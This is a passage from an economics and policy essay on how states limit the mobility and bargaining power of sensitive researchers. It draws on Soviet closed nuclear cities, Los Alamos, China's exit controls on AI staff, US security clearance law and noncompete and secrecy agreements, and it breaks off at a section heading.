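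The rules loosened in 1954, when the directors of the nuclear facilities gained the power to let selected workers leave for vacations, treatment or study if the security police agreed. In 1957 all residents got passes for short trips. Bukharin writes that residents could leave for a day whenever they wanted, while Gateway to Russia reports that the passes at first allowed one trip a week and that people who came back late could lose theirs for three months. By then the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles that could deter an attack, so it could take slightly more risk with its secrets.

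The state treated the people who built the cities much more harshly. In late 1947 more than 20,000 prisoners were working at Ozersk and about 10,000 at Sarov. When the work was done, the authorities sent them to the remote Vorkuta camps to finish their sentences and made them live in distant regions after their release. Some could not return to central Russia until 1955. Soldiers who had worked on the sites had to sign 25-year secrecy agreements, and the security police had orders to hire them as civilians for other special projects.

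Most of the German and Austrian scientists would eventually go home, so Soviet authorities kept the Germans out of weapons research and production and made them wait two years before leaving the country. Bukharin reports that they still gave the West much of its first information about the Soviet program. A state that cannot keep its researchers forever can limit what they learn, which also makes them less valuable to their next employer.

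A weapons designer who moved between the closed Soviet cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk would still have worked for the same ministry. She could not have joined a private competitor in an open city either, because the state employed nearly everyone. These cities are therefore poor evidence of how much a closed location would lower the pay of a researcher who had rival offers, but much better evidence of how far a state can go to make leaving difficult.

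### Did the privileges pay for the restrictions?

Workers at the closed cities' plants earned 15 to 20 percent extra, according to Gateway to Russia. They also had better health care, less crime and reliable supplies of food. One resident recalled that when her family moved to a closed city in the 1980s, the shops were overflowing, while people elsewhere were standing in long lines for food.

From the mid-1950s, the state paid a bonus of half a month's salary to workers who agreed to spend a vacation inside the city. A worker who took the bonus presumably valued a trip outside at less than that, unless she expected officials to refuse her request anyway.

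Economists since Adam Smith have expected unpleasant jobs to pay more than pleasant ones that need the same skills, but this depends on workers being able to turn them down. In Stalin's time, workers often had no realistic way to refuse. Some of the first scientists at Sarov said long afterward that they had expected to leave once the first bomb was tested. Later the program had to attract young scientists by promising them an apartment in Moscow and permission to live there. Those recruits could evidently bargain a little, and part of what they asked for was the ability to leave. A few prominent scientists left Sarov early because they would otherwise have lost their right to live in Moscow.

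Privileges that helped attract recruits could also make it harder for them to leave. If the researcher in the running example saved a raise of 1 a year for five years, she would have 5 to spend on moving. A better flat or a well-stocked shop might be worth as much to her each year, but she could not save any of that value.

Guido Friebel and Sergei Guriev argued in *Attaching Workers through In-Kind Payments* (2005) that firms in declining Russian towns could keep workers by paying them partly in goods and services, which left them without the cash to move. In their model, this works only where a few employers dominate the local labor market, because elsewhere a competitor could hire workers away by offering cash. Data on Russian households and firms supported the theory. Friebel and Guriev also found that the arrangement could benefit employees, though it harmed the unemployed and the self-employed.

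The privileges in the nuclear cities probably compensated people who had a choice about coming, and also made residents more dependent on the state the longer they stayed. Savings or a flat in Moscow would have compensated them without making them as dependent. The state gave those flats mainly to the senior scientists it most needed to please.

### When the money ran out

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the government could no longer afford to supply the cities as it had. In *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities*, Sokova describes how specialists who had been well paid came to earn meager wages, often paid several months late. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, killed himself after months of being unable to pay his staff. Workers in the closed cities struck repeatedly over unpaid wages in the mid-1990s, and tens of thousands of nuclear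 workers across Russia joined protests in September 1998.

The nuclear workers' threat to stop work was credible because they were not getting paid anyway and had little to lose. But the government also had little to lose, because it no longer needed the work and could not pay for it. Production of new warheads had fallen to less than a tenth of its 1990 level, according to *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999), and officials planned to cut defense staff in the cities from 75,000 to 40,000 by 2005.

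The fences made it harder for workers to find other work, but they did not cause the unpaid wages, since millions of other Russians also went without wages in the 1990s. The government had been trying since 1988 to move nuclear workers into civilian production, but its first program failed because of secrecy and a lack of investment and business skills. A foreigner who wanted to visit a closed city, perhaps to invest in it, typically had to wait at least 45 days for permission.

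In 1998 the government let the cities keep their tax revenues to invest in new businesses. According to Sokova, the main result was accusations that local officials had taken kickbacks to let outside companies register there and avoid tax. The government withdrew the benefit in 2001.

Bukharin and colleagues found that residents still favored keeping the cities separate from the surrounding regions because it protected them from crime. They may have valued the fence more once it mainly kept other people out. People who had spent decades there had also built their lives around it, and those who hated it most had probably left.

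### Would they have worked abroad?

Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. Valentin Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001) reports a 1999 survey of several hundred specialists, including staff in five of the ten nuclear cities. More than 60 percent of the nuclear specialists earned less than $50 a month, 58 percent had taken second jobs, and 89 percent said their living conditions had worsened since 1992. Yet only 14 percent said they would like to work outside Russia, and 6 percent were willing to go to any country.

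Those shares are low for people in such poverty. Many respondents probably had families and homes they did not want to leave, or felt loyal to their country. Some may also have been afraid to admit that they wanted to leave, because the security service still controlled access to the cities. Even 6 percent would have been enough for a foreign weapons program, which might need only a few experts.

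*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, reports a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20 percent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. This figure is not comparable with Tikhonov's, because people may consider a job without wanting it, and because this survey was not limited to the nuclear cities.

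Ball and Gerber also found that scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to consider working in those countries. The grants were not assigned at random, so some of the difference may reflect which scientists applied. But the result makes sense if scientists considered going abroad mainly because they needed money.

The largest source of such grants was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up in 1992. It paid former weapons scientists directly for civilian research. A grant gave them a second income without requiring them to move, although their institutes generally had to host the projects and the Russian government had to approve them. Because the United States was willing to pay the scientists not to take a job that few of them wanted, they gained some bargaining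 power with the American government, but they still had little with the Russian government.

A later American program, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, tried to create permanent civilian jobs in the closed cities. Congress limited its funding to $7.5 million in 2000, or about $58 for each of the roughly 130,000 people who worked at nuclear facilities in the ten cities. American government auditors found that 70 percent of the program's spending had taken place in the United States. The program opened computing centers in Sarov and Snezhinsk and arranged access to more than $100 million in loans for small businesses, but by April 2001 the businesses had borrowed less than $1.5 million. Sokova lists restricted access and remoteness among the main obstacles to private investment. The Soviet government had closed the cities to keep out spies, but the barriers were now also keeping out employers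 that both governments wanted to attract.

### Los Alamos

The American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, which opened on an isolated mesa in New Mexico in 1943, had many of the same rules. Residents used a post office box in Santa Fe as their address, and censors read their mail. Residents could not tell relatives where they lived or what they were doing, and they needed special permission for personal trips beyond the surrounding area. The army owned the houses, and many scientists' wives took jobs in the laboratory or the school.

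But most of the scientists expected to stay only until the end of the war, and many had university posts to return to. Some used their alternatives to bargain before they arrived. The army had planned to make the scientists officers, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had agreed. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, who already had war work at a radar laboratory in Massachusetts, objected that military discipline would ruin the research. Oppenheimer's laboratory opened under civilian management. Bacher agreed to join, but told Oppenheimer that his acceptance would count as his resignation if the army took over. Rabi kept working on radar and served as a consultant.

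Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's first deputy, left after about six weeks. He complained that the security policy kept scientists from sharing what they needed to know and that talk of censoring letters and phone calls depressed him. He could go back to his position at Westinghouse, an electrical company. He would probably have found it harder to leave two years later, because he would have known much more about the bomb.

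Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, he asked to go home, and he left at the end of the year. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that the security chief produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could show that the agents had invented much of it, but he had broken a rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which made him vulnerable.

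He got permission to leave on condition that he told nobody at the laboratory why. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box containing his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he never got it back.

Rotblat was able to leave because he had a post at the University of Liverpool and did not want to continue with weapons work. His departure had no visible effect on the project. In Hirschman's terms, he could use exit but not voice, and because he left without explaining why, his colleagues could not follow his example. Rotblat thought that several of them agreed with him about Germany but feared for their careers if they acted alone. Managers of a state AI project who feared a walkout could make the same bargain with each objector, letting her leave quickly if she kept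 her reasons to herself.

During the war, people stayed at Los Alamos mainly because they wanted to finish the work and could not do it anywhere else. Many scientists left within months of the Japanese surrender. The laboratory then had to compete with universities for staff, and the government had to improve the housing and roads of what had been a temporary camp.

### China's controls on AI staff

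China has started to restrict the travel of AI researchers without moving them to closed cities. In 2025, the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not forbid it, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* dates the advice to March 2025 and says officials were worried about leaks, theft and poaching.

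In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the advice had become a requirement, and that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before any trip abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. Bloomberg's sources were all unnamed and did not know how many staff the rule covered. The industry ministry and both companies did not respond to questions. Some engineers had already had to report their travel plans. Nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms had faced restrictions for years, but applying such restrictions to private companies was new.

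The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026) reports that the published rules came later. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved them at the end of June and released them on July 31, and they took effect on September 15. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central authorities may stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on exports or technology transfers in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The article limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no limit for this one. Article 6, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation, exceptions that could easily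 cover an AI researcher.

Two lawyers, Song and Guan (2026), stress that officials can use Article 4 against someone only if she has broken a rule, not simply because of her occupation or employer. They also write that the regulation does not create a general system of exit approvals. If they are right, the approvals that Bloomberg described must rest on some other authority, because officials reportedly require them from people who have broken no rule.

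The lawyers nevertheless advise companies to check carefully before an employee joins an overseas competitor, and to consider whether even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology. A researcher who wants to leave for a foreign lab may not know whether she can legally take what she remembers with her. She would also be taking a risk if she described a job interview abroad as a vacation, because immigration officers may refuse to let people leave if they submit false statements, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026).

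The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, who said that the security grounds "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" and that outsiders would learn how China applied the rules only once it had used them. A draft that the government published in October could widen the reach of Article 4. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, including the weights and source code of models above certain performance thresholds, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports. Open-source technology would be exempt. A longer list would give researchers more ways to break the rules and lose their right to travel.

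On September 28 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* attributes this to unnamed people, two of whom said that officials had already notified several people. It was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the list, and Article 4 does not mention relatives. Several newspapers carried the story, but they do not corroborate each other because they all relied on Bloomberg's sources.

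If the report is right, the family rule is probably the more effective of the two. A researcher with permission to attend a conference in Singapore could decide not to return, and officials would find out too late. She is much less likely to do that if her husband and daughter are still in Hangzhou. In the running example, a foreign offer worth 12 would beat anything available at home, unless she valued separation from her family at minus 10.

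These controls have not given China's government a monopsony. A researcher at ByteDance can still move to Tencent, as about 30 recently did, and domestic offers can still raise her pay. But she loses the chance to leave for a foreign lab, the alternative that would matter most if the state later took over the domestic ones. Foreign offers also limit how far Chinese companies can hold down pay, particularly for the few people American labs would hire at almost any salary.

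The controls may also drive away some of the people China wants. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers might have to choose between staying at home and going abroad earlier in their careers, before they became important enough to restrict. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age that China had done well at bringing talent back, but joked that their returns might now be "one way journeys". A Chinese researcher in California who expects to lose her freedom to travel will want a better offer before she goes home, much as Soviet recruits wanted a flat in Moscow.

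### American limits on working for foreigners

The United States does not require AI researchers to get permission to travel, and its courts have given citizens some protection against such a rule. In the early 1950s the State Department refused passports to people it suspected of communist sympathies, including the chemist Linus Pauling. In 1958 the Supreme Court held in *Kent v. Dulles* that the right to travel is part of a citizen's liberty, and that Congress had not authorized officials to refuse passports because of people's beliefs. But in 1981 the Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad.

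American law has instead restricted certain kinds of work done for foreigners. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred "US persons" from helping to develop or make advanced chips at many Chinese plants without a license. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as anyone in the United States. Equipment companies pulled their American staff out of Chinese factories within days. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They had to choose between leaving their jobs, giving up their citizenship and seeking a license.

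The rule made a good outside option illegal, but the engineers kept the right to live in China and to quit their American employers. A year later, the department exempted individuals working for companies based in the United States and many allied countries. The rule covers chips, not the training of AI models. A similar rule for model training would close Chinese labs to American researchers, but they could still go to a lab in London or Paris. It would therefore reduce their bargaining power only if they had been willing to work in China, or if other governments copied it.

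Congress passed a stricter law for former intelligence staff in 2022, and tightened it later that year, after some of them had helped the United Arab Emirates hack into phones and computers. People who have held certain sensitive intelligence posts may never do security, intelligence or military work for the governments of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Syria. The ban lasts 30 months for other foreign governments. The law also covers work for companies that a foreign government controls or largely finances. Officials can grant waivers, but a person who knowingly breaks the law can face up to five years in prison.

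If an American intelligence agency ran a state AI project, it could bring its researchers under this law by designating their posts as sensitive. Thirty months is long enough for a specialist in training frontier models to fall out of date. She could still join an independent private lab abroad, but the ban might also apply if that lab relied on its government for funding and did military work. As more foreign governments took control of their labs, she could legally take fewer jobs abroad.

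## Security clearances as a license to work

A rival lab's offer is worth little to a researcher if the government will not let her do the job. A *security clearance* is a government decision that a person may see classified information, and the government can suspend or withdraw it. In late 2026 most frontier AI research in the United States needs no clearance, so evidence on how clearances affect bargaining comes mainly from government staff and defense contractors. A secret state project would almost certainly require clearances, and private labs might too if they took on enough classified work.

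### Getting a clearance

A researcher cannot apply for a clearance on her own. She has to be a US citizen with a job that requires access to classified information, and a government agency has to sponsor her (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026, *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*). If she works for a contractor, the company needs a clearance too. According to Mondaq, a new company usually cannot get one without a classified contract, but it may need to see classified information to learn what the government wants to buy. In September 2026 the Pentagon opened a three-year pilot program to clear selected newcomers earlier, beginning with makers of equipment for countering unmanned systems at sea. If frontier research were classified, people who left a state project to found a lab, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, would need the state to clear their company before they could do the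 same work.

Once she has a sponsor, the researcher fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators check her records and may interview her. An official then judges her against 13 criteria, including foreign influence, finances, drug use and personal conduct. Few facts disqualify anyone automatically, but her husband's unpaid taxes can count against her, and so can using marijuana, even where state law allows it. If she passes, she signs a secrecy agreement that still binds her after she leaves the job.

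High-risk vetting cases, including those for Top Secret clearances, took an average of 148 days from start to finish in the first three months of 2026, down from 205 in the previous quarter, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government. The target is 75 days. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

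The average for contractors' staff is higher, partly because it includes every case. ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site, reports that a first Top Secret clearance takes them 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. Those figures come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does about 95 percent of background investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). All such figures are approximate. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide from another recruiting site, reports that government auditors found 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate.

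The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of workers can start sooner on a preliminary decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Someone who starts on an interim clearance is in a weak position because officials can withdraw it during the investigation without a hearing.

### Keeping it

The government keeps checking a cleared researcher's records while she holds the job, and she must report certain changes in her life. If the checks find nothing, she can change employers easily. Agencies must generally accept each other's clearances, and transfers within the Department of War take about two days on average.

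An unresolved alert can stop such a move. ClearanceJobs reports that people with open cases often keep working in their current posts but cannot transfer to a new contract, and that companies cannot reliably estimate how long DCSA will take to resolve a case. A researcher in that position could lose her outside option while her employer still had full use of her work.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Program* (1992), a contractor's employee who may lose her clearance normally gets written reasons, 20 days to answer them, a hearing at which she can cross-examine witnesses, and a chance to appeal. She therefore has more procedural protection than most American employees, whose employers can dismiss them without giving a reason. But if officials decide that she poses an imminent threat, they can suspend her clearance before they finish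 her case.

The hearing still favors the government. She has to persuade the judge that clearing her is "clearly consistent with the national interest". The judge may consider classified records that she cannot see, but then only the head of a department can rule against her. A department head can also deny her a hearing by deciding that holding one would endanger national security.

These rules do not cover the most restricted intelligence material and special programs, which would probably include much of a state AI project. For intelligence material, DCSA's *Appeal an Investigation Decision* (2025) describes a different process, in which a judge hears the employee but can only recommend an outcome, and an appeals board within the employee's own part of the department decides.

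An appeal can also take a long time. Jones's *DOHA Hearings* describes a contractor's software engineer who received the government's reasons in May 2025 and lost her case 266 days later. A government shutdown kept the judges at home for 43 of those days. Someone who loses cannot reapply for a year, and then needs an employer willing to apply on her behalf. Someone who wins can recover lost pay only by proving that the department was grossly negligent, and cannot recover lawyers' fees or the value of jobs she missed.

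Employers can affect the outcome too. If a contractor dismisses a researcher during her clearance case, she no longer needs access to secrets, and officials will usually drop the case unless a hearing has begun or they have already reached a decision. If they have suspended her clearance, she can insist in writing that they continue the case. Otherwise she may have to look for work with the accusations unanswered.

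### What she stands to lose

A researcher who loses her security clearance loses access to every job that requires one, not just her current job. Suppose her lab pays her 7 to match a rival's offer, and both jobs require a clearance. If the lab dismisses her, she can go to the rival and still earn 7. If the government revokes her clearance, she has only the job outside frontier AI, which is worth 2.

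The risk of a refusal also reduces what a job offer is worth. If she has to resign before she knows whether the government will clear her at the rival, and the chance that it will is *p*, her outside option is worth

7p + 2(1 − p).

Under alternating offers, she can get 5 without the rival, so the rival's offer raises her pay only if *p* is above 60 percent. At 80 percent, her outside option is worth 6, and her lab can keep her for 6 instead of 7. Her threat to resign over the surveillance contract is credible only if *p* is above 70 percent, because staying at the fixed salary of 7.5 is worth 5.5 to her while the contract continues.

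For most cleared researchers *p* is probably close to 100 percent, and competing contractors would still have to bid for them. But the state could lower *p* sharply for the few who objected to how it used their work. It could therefore let contractors compete on pay while keeping a monopolist's power over how the work is used.

None of the 13 criteria covers disagreement with a policy, and federal law forbids agencies to revoke clearances in retaliation for certain lawful disclosures. Published contractor cases mostly concern ordinary problems such as debt. But AI researchers often have relatives, colleagues or investments abroad, so an unfriendly official could find many reasons to question them. Joseph Rotblat's harmless meeting in Santa Fe similarly gave security officers at Los Alamos something to use against him.

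### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a naval submarine facility in Washington State. The navy refused him a clearance because of his past drinking problems and his criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed. It then dismissed him because the job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees.

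In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could check whether Egan had needed a clearance and whether the navy had followed the proper procedures, but not whether the navy was right to refuse him. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and that officials should err, if they must, on the side of refusal.

Lower courts have since applied the ruling widely. A researcher dismissed by a private lab can ask a court to decide whether the lab's explanation is a pretext for racial discrimination, but if an agency revokes her clearance, most courts will refuse to examine its reasons even when she alleges discrimination.

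Courts have allowed some constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe*, also decided in 1988, the Supreme Court let a former CIA employee argue that his dismissal violated the Constitution. In December 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked Trump's order to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. But the judge left agencies free to revoke it for other reasons through their normal procedures. A researcher would therefore have her best chance in court if officials openly punished her for what she said, and a much worse one if they cited her finances.

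### Oppenheimer

After directing Los Alamos during the war, J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. By December 1953 he was only a consultant, with about six months left on his contract. That month the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told him that the commission was suspending his clearance. Oppenheimer could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing.

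The charges against J. Robert Oppenheimer covered his communist friends and relatives, a false story he had told security officers in 1943, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission had known most of the facts about his past when it cleared him in 1947. During the hearing, which took about four weeks in April and May 1954, the FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers. The lawyers had no clearances and had to leave the room when the board discussed secrets. The board voted two to one against him, and the commission agreed, four to one, a day before his contract expired.

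Isidor Rabi, who had advised Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, told the board that if the commission did not want Oppenheimer's advice, it could simply stop consulting him. Oppenheimer would have lost one part-time job if the commission had let his contract run out, but revoking his clearance kept him out of all secret nuclear work and ended his influence on weapons policy.

Oppenheimer kept his main job after he lost his clearance. He was director of the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research center in Princeton that did not require one, and he stayed until 1966. Few people have such a good alternative. A specialist in training the largest AI models would probably lose much more if she could work only on unclassified projects.

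Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest against the decision on Oppenheimer, but the laboratory went on building weapons. Many physicists shunned Edward Teller, who had testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in other hands. Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, warned the board that it might appear to be trying a man for his opinions. It is hard to know how many scientists kept their opinions to themselves afterward. But anyone who advised the government could now see that it might reconsider facts about a person that it had accepted for years. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

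### Krebs and SentinelOne

On April 9, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance held by Chris Krebs. Krebs had led the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until November 2020, when Trump fired him for publicly defending the security of the election Trump had just lost. By 2025 he was a senior executive at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. Trump also ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of other people at organizations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, while they reviewed whether those people should keep them.

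SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week after the order. He said the decision was his alone and that he needed to concentrate on fighting the order.

Orders like this can make someone expensive to hire even for a job that needs no clearance. In the running example, a rival that hired the researcher for 7 would gain 3 a year. If it saw a one-in-four chance that hiring her would cost it 16 in classified business, its expected loss would be 4, and it would not make the offer. SentinelOne had few clearances to lose, but a frontier lab with large defense contracts would risk losing far more.

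Trump used similar orders in 2025 against law firms that had employed or represented his opponents. Four firms sued, and district judges ruled for all of them, although the government appealed. Other firms made deals with the White House instead. A lab deciding whether to hire a prominent critic might also prefer to avoid a dispute with the government, even if it expected to win in court.

### When a clearance raises pay

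A clearance can also strengthen a worker's position, because cleared people are scarce and can start at once. Suppose a contractor hires an uncleared researcher at 7 a year and she can do nothing useful for the 243 days before her clearance arrives. The contractor will have paid her about 4.7 by then. Contractors competing for someone with the same skills and an active clearance might bid up to that much extra, which over three years is about 1.6 a year, or 22 percent of the salary. In practice the premium should be smaller, since most new staff can do something useful while they wait.

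Recruiters commonly quote pay premiums of 10 to 20 percent for cleared workers, based largely on salary surveys. These figures do not separate the value of the clearance from the worker's skills or location. Cleared staff are often experienced engineers or former military specialists, and many live around Washington, where pay is high. No published study seems to compare similar workers who differed only in whether, or when, they got a clearance.

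The nearest careful estimate of the wage premium is for occupational licenses, like those that nurses and electricians need. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger, in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), found that licensed American workers earned about 18 percent more than otherwise similar unlicensed workers. Part of that gap may reflect skills that their survey did not measure. A clearance is also easier to lose than most licenses.

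Most of the premium for frontier work would disappear if only one employer could use that work. A cleared researcher would still have some leverage, because her employer would want to avoid an eight-month wait for a replacement, but no other lab would bid for her. Ordinary defense contractors might, so a clearance could raise the value of her best job outside frontier AI from 2 to perhaps 3. Revoking the clearance would remove that gain too.

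DCSA says that AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*), although official averages do not yet show a drop anywhere near that large. Faster vetting would let her find out sooner whether a rival could employ her, but it would also let her own lab replace her sooner.

### Foreign researchers

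A rule that only citizens could do frontier research would exclude many people before any background investigation. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The labs do not publish their own figures. The estimate includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer than 70 percent, but probably still a large share.

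Officials can give noncitizens limited access to classified information, but they rarely do. Export rules are more lenient because they treat permanent residents like citizens. However, showing controlled technology to any other foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The employer may need a license for each person, and has to keep them away from the controlled work while the application is pending.

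On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on June 30. According to Just Security, administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea when the industry objected. If the government had applied such a rule to every lab, a foreign researcher could not have escaped it by changing employers.

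Visas already make it risky for many foreign researchers to lose their jobs. Someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or change her status before she has to leave the country. The most distinguished researchers can apply for permanent residence without an employer, but those born in China or India may wait years to get it. The Emirates reform raised migrants' earnings by letting them change employers, which suggests that tying visas less closely to employers can increase pay. If one state employer did all the frontier work, a foreign researcher who quarreled with it could lose both her profession and her right to stay in the country.

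The state would also lose scarce staff by excluding foreigners. In the earlier example of a single employer, each extra unit of pay attracted 100 more researchers. If 40 of those 100 were not citizens, each unit would attract only 60, and an employer that needed 500 people would have to pay 8.3 units instead of 5. The exclusion would therefore give citizens more bargaining power.

The rejected researchers could also work for competitors. Noahpinion, in *America is still beating China in the AI race*, warns that the Trump administration could squander the American lead by pushing Chinese researchers out of the country. Slow vetting also limits which citizens the state can use. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds existing hiring and clearance procedures too slow to bring in outside AI experts during a national security crisis. jhallard adds that clearance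 rules split a lab's staff into groups that cannot talk freely to each other.

The security concerns are real, however. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen with permanent US residence, for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should take responsibility for the labs' security instead of leaving it to the companies.

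Just Security's article proposes matching the vetting to the harm a person could do. Most staff would get only basic checks. People who worked with unreleased models or tested them for dangerous abilities would also have to answer questions about their foreign contacts. The strictest checks would apply to the few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards. Researchers from China would still need export licenses for some work, and labs might have to keep them out of certain weapons-related tests, but most could keep their jobs.

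Such vetting can go wrong, especially if officials automate it. The Pentagon plans to use software to screen the academics it funds for ties to adversaries, after an inspector general found that it had too few staff to check more than 27,000 research awards. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports warnings that the software may misread the timing or nature of research partnerships. A false match could harm Chinese American citizens as easily as Chinese visitors.

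Just Security's article also suggests that the government could vet labs' employees itself and send the labs only a recommendation, withholding sensitive evidence. California law gives job candidates a right to request copies of some background reports, and the article recommends that Congress override such rules for certain sensitive AI jobs. A researcher could then face the same unfavorable recommendation at every lab without learning why. Unless Congress also gave her a right to appeal, she would have less protection than a defense contractor's employee has now.

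## Noncompete clauses and lifelong secrecy duties

An employer may want to control what a researcher does with its secrets long after she leaves, whether or not she ever needed a clearance. Private labs rely on promises that researchers make when they join or leave. A state can require broader promises of this kind, keep them in force for life and prosecute people who break them.

### What she promises

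A noncompete clause restricts where a worker can work after she leaves a job. A *secrecy duty* can bar her from disclosing protected information, using it, or both. For example, a baker might promise not to open another bakery in town for a year after leaving a shop. She might also promise not to tell anyone the shop's recipe, or not to bake from it herself.

A noncompete keeps the researcher out of the rival lab while her knowledge goes out of date. Suppose 2 of the rival's offer of 7 is for general skills such as programming, and 5 is for her knowledge of how to train frontier models. If a one-year bar halved the value of that knowledge, the rival would offer 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. Under alternating offers she can get 5 without any rival, so an offer of 4.5 would not help her, and her pay would fall from 7 to 5.

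The 50 percent decay rate is an assumption. The offer would still raise her pay if her knowledge kept more than 60 percent of its value, and a quick learner might catch up within months of returning to work.

The calculation also leaves out what she lives on during the year she waits. If her old lab paid her 5 for that year, and she then spent two years at the rival for 4.5 a year, leaving would be worth 14 over three years, compared with 15 for staying. If she had to take the job worth 2 for the first year, leaving would be worth only 11.

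A ban on disclosure usually hurts her less, because she can do the rival's job well without revealing her old lab's secrets. A ban on use, which might never end, limits the work she can do there. If it covered 40 percent of her frontier knowledge, the rival's offer would fall to 5 and no longer help her.

### When she cannot leave her knowledge behind

Much of what an experienced researcher knows is which ideas do not work. She cannot forget that a certain training method wasted three months, and she uses that information whenever she avoids the method. If the law protects that information, she may be able to comply with her secrecy duty only by doing a different kind of work. A lifelong secrecy duty then has the same effect as a noncompete with no end date.

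American courts disagree about how far an employer can take this argument. William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete, accepted a job at Quaker. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months, reasoning that he would inevitably rely on PepsiCo's plans.

California courts reject that reasoning. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an appeals court refused to enforce an agreement that defined confidential information so broadly that it covered almost anything usable in securities trading. The court held that the agreement barred a former employee from his field for life.

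A California employer can still get help from a court if it has evidence that someone took files. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, from working on generative AI at OpenAI after xAI accused him of copying its confidential material.

### What noncompetes do to pay

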